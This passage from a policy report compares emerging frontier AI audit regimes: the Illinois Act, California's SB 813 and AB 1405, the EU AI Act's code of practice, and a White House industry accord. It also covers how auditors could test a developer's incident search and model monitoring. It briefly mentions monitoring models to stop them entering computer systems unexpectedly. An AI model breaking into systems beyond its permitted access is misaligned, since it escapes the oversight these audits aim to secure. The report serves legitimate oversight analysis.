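The search found the four known incidents and no others that were as bad or worse. This is reassuring but not strong evidence, because a search that misses half of all incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time, and Anthropic already knew what those four looked like. The reviewer was also one of Anthropic's own models. An outside auditor could measure the search better by planting a few hundred invented incidents of different kinds. The auditor would need to repeat this test whenever the developer changed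 the search or the models it covers.

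## How the first audit rules for frontier AI compare

METR can review Anthropic only because Anthropic agrees to it. Governments have begun to write rules for such audits. Illinois will require large frontier developers to hire an outside auditor every year from 2028. California has passed two laws about who may audit AI, but neither requires developers to hire an auditor. The European Union expects outside evaluators to test the most capable models, and its officials can demand access to those models. Six companies have promised the White House that they will each hire an external auditor by December 31, 2026.

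| | Illinois | California SB 813 | California AB 1405 | European Union | White House pledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers with a model above 10^26 operations and revenue above $500 million | Auditors that apply | Anyone who audits AI controls that state law requires | Developers of models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10^25 operations | Six companies |
| Is it compulsory? | Yes, from 2028 | No | Auditors must register from 2029 | The Act is; its code of practice is not | No |
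| Who picks and pays the auditor | Developer | Client, at market rates | Client | Developer; officials can also run or commission tests | Company |
| What the auditor may see | "Reasonably necessary" materials | Left open | Left open, but the report must list gaps | Strong versions of the model; officials can demand access | Left open |
| Standard | The Act and the developer's own framework | Auditor's proposed methods | Industry standards, if any exist | The Act and the code | Companies' internal standards |
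| Who checks the auditor | Nobody | A state agency | A state agency, after complaints | Officials can test the model again | Nobody named |
| What is published | Summary and redacted report | Criteria for auditors | Register of auditors | Summaries, where necessary | Left open |
| After a bad result | Fines of up to $1 million, then $3 million, for violations | Nothing automatic | Nothing automatic | Fines of up to 3% of turnover; withdrawal of the model | Left open |

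### Illinois: a compulsory audit by an auditor the developer chooses

Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law on July 6, 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The state Senate voted for it 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026).

Published summaries disagree about when it starts. The law firm Cooley gives January 1, 2028, but the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* takes effect a year earlier and postpones only the safety framework and the audit. These duties begin on January 1, 2027, some of them for smaller frontier developers too:

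- filing a yearly statement with the state that names the developer's main owners and contacts, and paying a share of the cost of running the law
- publishing a report on each new frontier model
- reporting serious safety incidents within 72 hours
- sending the state regular summaries of the risks from models used internally
- protecting employees who report serious dangers

From January 1, 2028, large developers must also publish and follow a safety framework and hire an auditor every year. A company that becomes a large developer later has 90 days to start. The Act sets no deadline for finishing the audits, so the first reports may not appear until well into 2028 or later.

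The auditor has to say whether the developer has "substantially complied" with one section of the Act. That section covers the framework, the reports on new models, the summaries of internal risks and a ban on misleading statements. Incident reporting and whistleblower protection are in other sections, which the audit does not cover. A developer that hid a serious incident could therefore in principle get a clean report, although its framework must explain how it responds to incidents, and the auditor would have to check whether it had followed the framework.

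Illinois repeats the main weakness of California's SB 53 by letting developers write their own frameworks. The Illinois Act lists ten subjects that a framework must cover, including the security of model weights and the risks of internal use, but it sets no minimum level of safety for any of them. However, the auditor must assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether the executives in charge have enough authority, so a conscientious auditor could criticise a weak system.

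The Act gives the auditor access to all reasonably necessary materials, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes. It does not mention tests of the models themselves, so a developer could argue that documents are enough. The developer can also require the auditor to read sensitive documents on its premises and forbid notes and copies. This is a sensible protection against theft, but it would make the audit hard to check later. PCAOB inspectors judge a company audit from the auditor's file, and an AI auditor who could not take notes would have little evidence to keep in such a file.

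In Illinois, the developer and the auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee must not depend on the result. The auditor still has a reason to be lenient, because the developer decides whom to hire the following year. The Gujarat auditors misreported on a large scale under stricter rules, which limited how long a firm could keep a client. Illinois has no such limit and no cooling-off period. Its rules do not mention consulting, so a court might have to decide whether consulting fees count as a financial interest.

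Nobody accredits the auditors or inspects their work. The Act requires auditors to have "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety, but the developer judges whether they meet that standard when it hires them. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and explain the redactions as far as it safely can. It also sends the state the redacted copy, so officials normally start with the same evidence as the public.

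A bad report carries no penalty in itself, but if it shows that the developer broke the law or its own framework, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a later one. At its revenue in the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic takes in $3 million about every 23 minutes. The state cannot block or withdraw a model because of an audit. Bad publicity, or the use of the report in a lawsuit, may worry a developer more than the fine. Cooley warns that reports could become "roadmaps for regulators", which would make the audits useful to the state but also gives developers a reason to prefer a lenient auditor.

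The Act's ban on materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk is not limited to public statements, so it would probably cover lies to an auditor, a problem that company audits have exposed. Its protection for employees covers reports to the state, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, but does not mention outside auditors. Someone who lost a job for talking to an auditor, as Tomek Korbak says he did at OpenAI, might not be able to rely on that protection.

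Illinois's audit rules most resemble the EU's rules for online platforms. Under both, the company chooses and pays a private firm to check its compliance every year, then publishes a redacted report. Neither has a specialised body that inspects the auditors. The EU rules are stricter about auditors' consulting work, and they require platforms to respond to the auditor's recommendations, whereas Illinois requires recommendations but no response.

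State senator Mary Edly-Allen, who sponsored the bill, argued in a statement from the Illinois Senate Democrats for safeguards "before a preventable catastrophe occurs". Da Costa reports in *America's Toughest AI Safety Law Just Passed in Illinois* that OpenAI supported the bill and industry trade groups opposed it.

Lawyers disagree about how much the Illinois Act complicates compliance. Levi and colleagues see it as part of a patchwork of state rules. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the laws of California, New York and Illinois as largely harmonised, and as a national standard in practice. "Harmonised" fits most of the Act better, since much of it follows California's law. The main exception is the audit, and Latham & Watkins finds nothing like it in California's or New York's law.

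### California: rules for auditors, but no duty to hire one

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on September 9, 2026. The final text of SB 813, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the state's Government Operations Agency until January 1, 2028 to work out how to designate "independent verification organizations", auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. The law explicitly does not require developers to use one.

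Many summaries of SB 813 describe earlier drafts, which went much further. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) collects the drafts' official digests. Under one draft, if a designated body had certified a model, the court in a lawsuit over injury or damage would have presumed that the developer took reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise. A later draft would have created a state commission on AI safety. The final law does neither, and an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit.

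Dropping the presumption removed the danger, which critics of such schemes had warned about, that a developer could gain legal protection through an easy audit. It also removed much of the reason to volunteer for an audit. A developer might still want one to reassure customers or insurers, but those with the most to hide will probably not ask for one.

An organisation that wants to be designated proposes its own tests and methods, and the agency decides whether the tests, methods and staff are good enough. An earlier version of the law, described by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, would have had the state publish an "advanced safety standard" for systems well above the legal minimum. The final law instead has the agency consult working groups whose members include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Letting organisations propose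 their own tests suits a field whose methods change quickly. But two designated organisations could apply different tests to the same model, and a developer could choose the organisation with the easier tests.

Clients can pay a designated organisation reasonable market rates, but the payment cannot depend on the result. The organisation must manage its conflicts of interest and stay free of the client's control. The agency must set up a procedure for suspending or removing organisations for reasons such as false statements, poor records or weak cybersecurity.

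The closest parallel to SB 813 is the FDA's mostly voluntary scheme for auditors of foreign food suppliers, but the bill has no equivalent of the FDA's rules on unannounced visits and urgent warnings to the government. Designated organisations report once a year on their methods, governance and funding. They need not report what they found at any developer, so an agency that relied on these reports would find it harder to spot a bad audit than a change of owner.

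AB 1405 applies to a wider group of auditors. From January 1, 2029, anyone who sells or carries out an audit of AI controls that state law requires must register first, according to the enacted text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Registration is much weaker than accreditation because auditors have to supply their contact details, certificates, procedures and a description of up to 500 words, but do not have to pass a test.

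The rules of conduct are stricter than those in Illinois. Auditors may not evaluate their own work, so a firm cannot design a developer's safeguards and then audit them. They also may not assign anyone who, in the past 12 months, held a responsible job at the client in the area under audit. The law is less strict about auditors going to work for clients. An earlier draft barred them from joining a client for a year after an audit, but the final version only bars them from seeking or accepting a job there during the audit.

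Licensed accountants can follow their own profession's rules instead, and the state accountancy board investigates complaints against them. This avoids duplicate rules, but it probably helps accounting firms enter a market where the work requires more than knowledge of internal controls.

AB 1405 requires the audit report to describe anything relevant that the auditor could not see or did not assess. Brundage and colleagues similarly want auditors to state what they took on trust. But the report goes to the client, and AB 1405 does not require anyone to publish it.

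The agency may investigate an auditor after a complaint and remove one that broke the rules, but it has no duty to inspect a sample of audits. This resembles the supervision of company auditors before 2002, when state boards licensed accountants but no PCAOB inspected their work. A client that receives a lenient report has no reason to complain, and outsiders usually cannot see the report. The most useful complaints may come from the auditor's own staff, whom the law protects from retaliation.

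Supporters and opponents of AB 1405 disagreed mostly about timing. The head of the Transparency Coalition, a campaign group, compared AI audits to the financial audits that business relies on and called the bill "a good first step", according to Citizen Portal. The California Chamber of Commerce called the bill premature because there were no objective standards for judging auditors, and warned that a register of auditors without such standards would spread poor audits and distrust. The Chamber was discussing an earlier draft, but the enacted law still has this problem because it requires auditors to follow industry standards only "to the extent appropriate standards are available".

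SB 813 could fill part of the gap if the agency's criteria are demanding. Omidyar Network (2026), a philanthropic organisation, supported the two bills as complementary for a similar reason, writing that together they set up a durable framework. Jerry McNerney, the senator behind SB 813, argued more generally that AI "poses significant risks" without effective guardrails (quoted by CIO Dive).

Virginia does not yet require frontier AI audits; HB 797 only orders a study. A study can end without reform, as the SEC's study of credit ratings did. Virginia also has little experience to draw on, because no state will have results from compulsory frontier audits before 2028.

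### The European Union: outside evaluators and officials with their own powers

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the Illinois threshold. The developer must test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Act does not require the developer to hire an outside auditor.

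A code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out how companies that choose to sign it can comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused. Companies that have not signed must show their compliance in some other way.

Qualified independent evaluators, as well as a signatory's own staff, must test a model, with two exceptions. A developer can skip the outside tests if it can show that the model is at least as safe as one it has already assessed. It can also skip them if it looked for an evaluator early enough, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, and found none. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The second exception is understandable because so few evaluators are available, but a developer that offers poor terms may be more likely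 to find none.

The code is more specific about access than the American rules are. Under it, evaluators should get enough information, computing power and time. It suggests at least 20 business days for most tests, several times what some evaluators had with Claude Sonnet 4.5. After release, developers must also give some independent evaluators free access to the most capable versions of the model, including versions with the fewest safeguards.

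The developer still chooses its main evaluator, but the European Commission does not have to rely on the result. Its AI Office can demand documents. If these are not enough to judge compliance, or if the office suspects a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. Developers must provide the access it requests, which can include source code, whereas the British institute has no comparable right.

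Since August 2026 the Commission has also been able to enforce these rules. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and order it to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. For a company with a turnover of $50 billion, the maximum fine is $1.5 billion, which is 500 times the highest fine for a single violation in Illinois.

The system resembles the EU's regime for radio devices, in which manufacturers do most of the checking and authorities can step in later. A laboratory can compare a radio signal with a fixed limit, but the AI Office can only repeat an evaluation, because there is no agreed limit to compare the result with.

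Signatories normally send the AI Office their risk report by the time they release a model, so the Office will usually examine the model only after people have begun to use it. The Act applies to models that companies put on the European market, and it is doubtful whether it covers a model that an American developer uses only internally. Illinois's law explicitly covers internal use. Legal powers also help only if officials use them in time, and Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors did not.

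Meta objected that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. The Commission replied to such concerns by promising signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty. Meta's objection has some merit, since the Act does not mention compulsory outside evaluators. But the AI Office can test a company's models even if the company declines to sign the code, as Meta did.

### The White House accord

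The White House announced its accord with AI companies on September 29, 2026. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president presented it as a way to work with the companies instead of regulating them. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a description of the accord as nonbinding.

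The accord had no deadlines until December 3, when officials agreed on some with SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. By December 31, each company is to form an internal safety team and "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety", according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The companies will also announce by then how they plan to monitor their models, for instance to stop them from entering computer systems unexpectedly.

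The companies will write the minimum standards for these controls themselves, but the standards are not due until January 31, 2027, a month after the auditors are supposed to be in place. An auditor hired in December will therefore not know what standards the client has to meet, unless the two agree on them in the contract. A company could keep its promise by signing a contract on December 31, because there is no deadline for finishing the audit, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*.

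Each company will also aim to have an independent committee of its board review compliance by the end of January. This improves on the Boeing board's oversight at the time of the 737 MAX crashes. Whether the review helps will depend on what the auditor can tell the directors, but the December statement does not require the auditor to report to them.

The pledge most resembles American food audits before 2011, when companies could choose and pay their auditors and no public body checked the work. A careful food buyer could at least send its own inspectors. A large customer of an AI developer could test a public model itself, but not one that the developer keeps for internal use.

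The best argument for the accord is its speed. If the companies keep their word, all six will have an auditor a year before Illinois can require one, and the auditors can gain experience before the law depends on them. Critics can answer that a company can leave the accord, or dismiss its auditor, without breaking any law.

The government's own tests have similar limits. A June executive order set up a voluntary 30-day window for national security agencies to examine powerful new models, but gave them no authority to approve or block a release, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). In September, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urged the administration to publish the framework for these reviews. It argued that Congress needed to see it before writing its own rules, and that the public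 must be able to oversee a government that reviews AI models.

### Can one audit satisfy several governments?

Developers will want to avoid a separate audit for every government. SB 813 requires California's agency to accept similar reports where practicable. Illinois will let a developer follow a federal law or guidance document instead of the state's rules, but only if that law or document requires independent audits at least substantially equivalent. The White House accord does not require anything, so it should not qualify.

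A suitable federal law is possible. *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a discussion draft that Trahan (2026) published in June, included a part on independent verification. The federal government could also try to remove the state rules without replacing them. The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* describes a Justice Department task force, set up in January 2026, whose only job is to challenge state AI laws. A successful challenge to the Illinois Act before 2028 would prevent the first compulsory frontier audits in the United States.

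If the Act survives, the two states' rules may overlap. A developer's safety framework must satisfy both SB 53 and the Illinois Act, so an auditor who examines it in San Francisco for Illinois may also assess controls that California requires. From 2029, that auditor would probably have to register in California and follow its stricter rules on conflicts of interest. In 2028, though, the Illinois audits will take place without California's register.

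The supply of auditors is a more immediate problem. Six companies have promised to hire one in the same month, but only a few organisations can test for the most dangerous abilities. Some companies may turn to large accounting firms, which have the staff to start quickly and could bring in specialists for the technical tests. Others may extend their contracts with evaluators they already use. Either choice would keep the December promise, but extending an existing contract may add no scrutiny.
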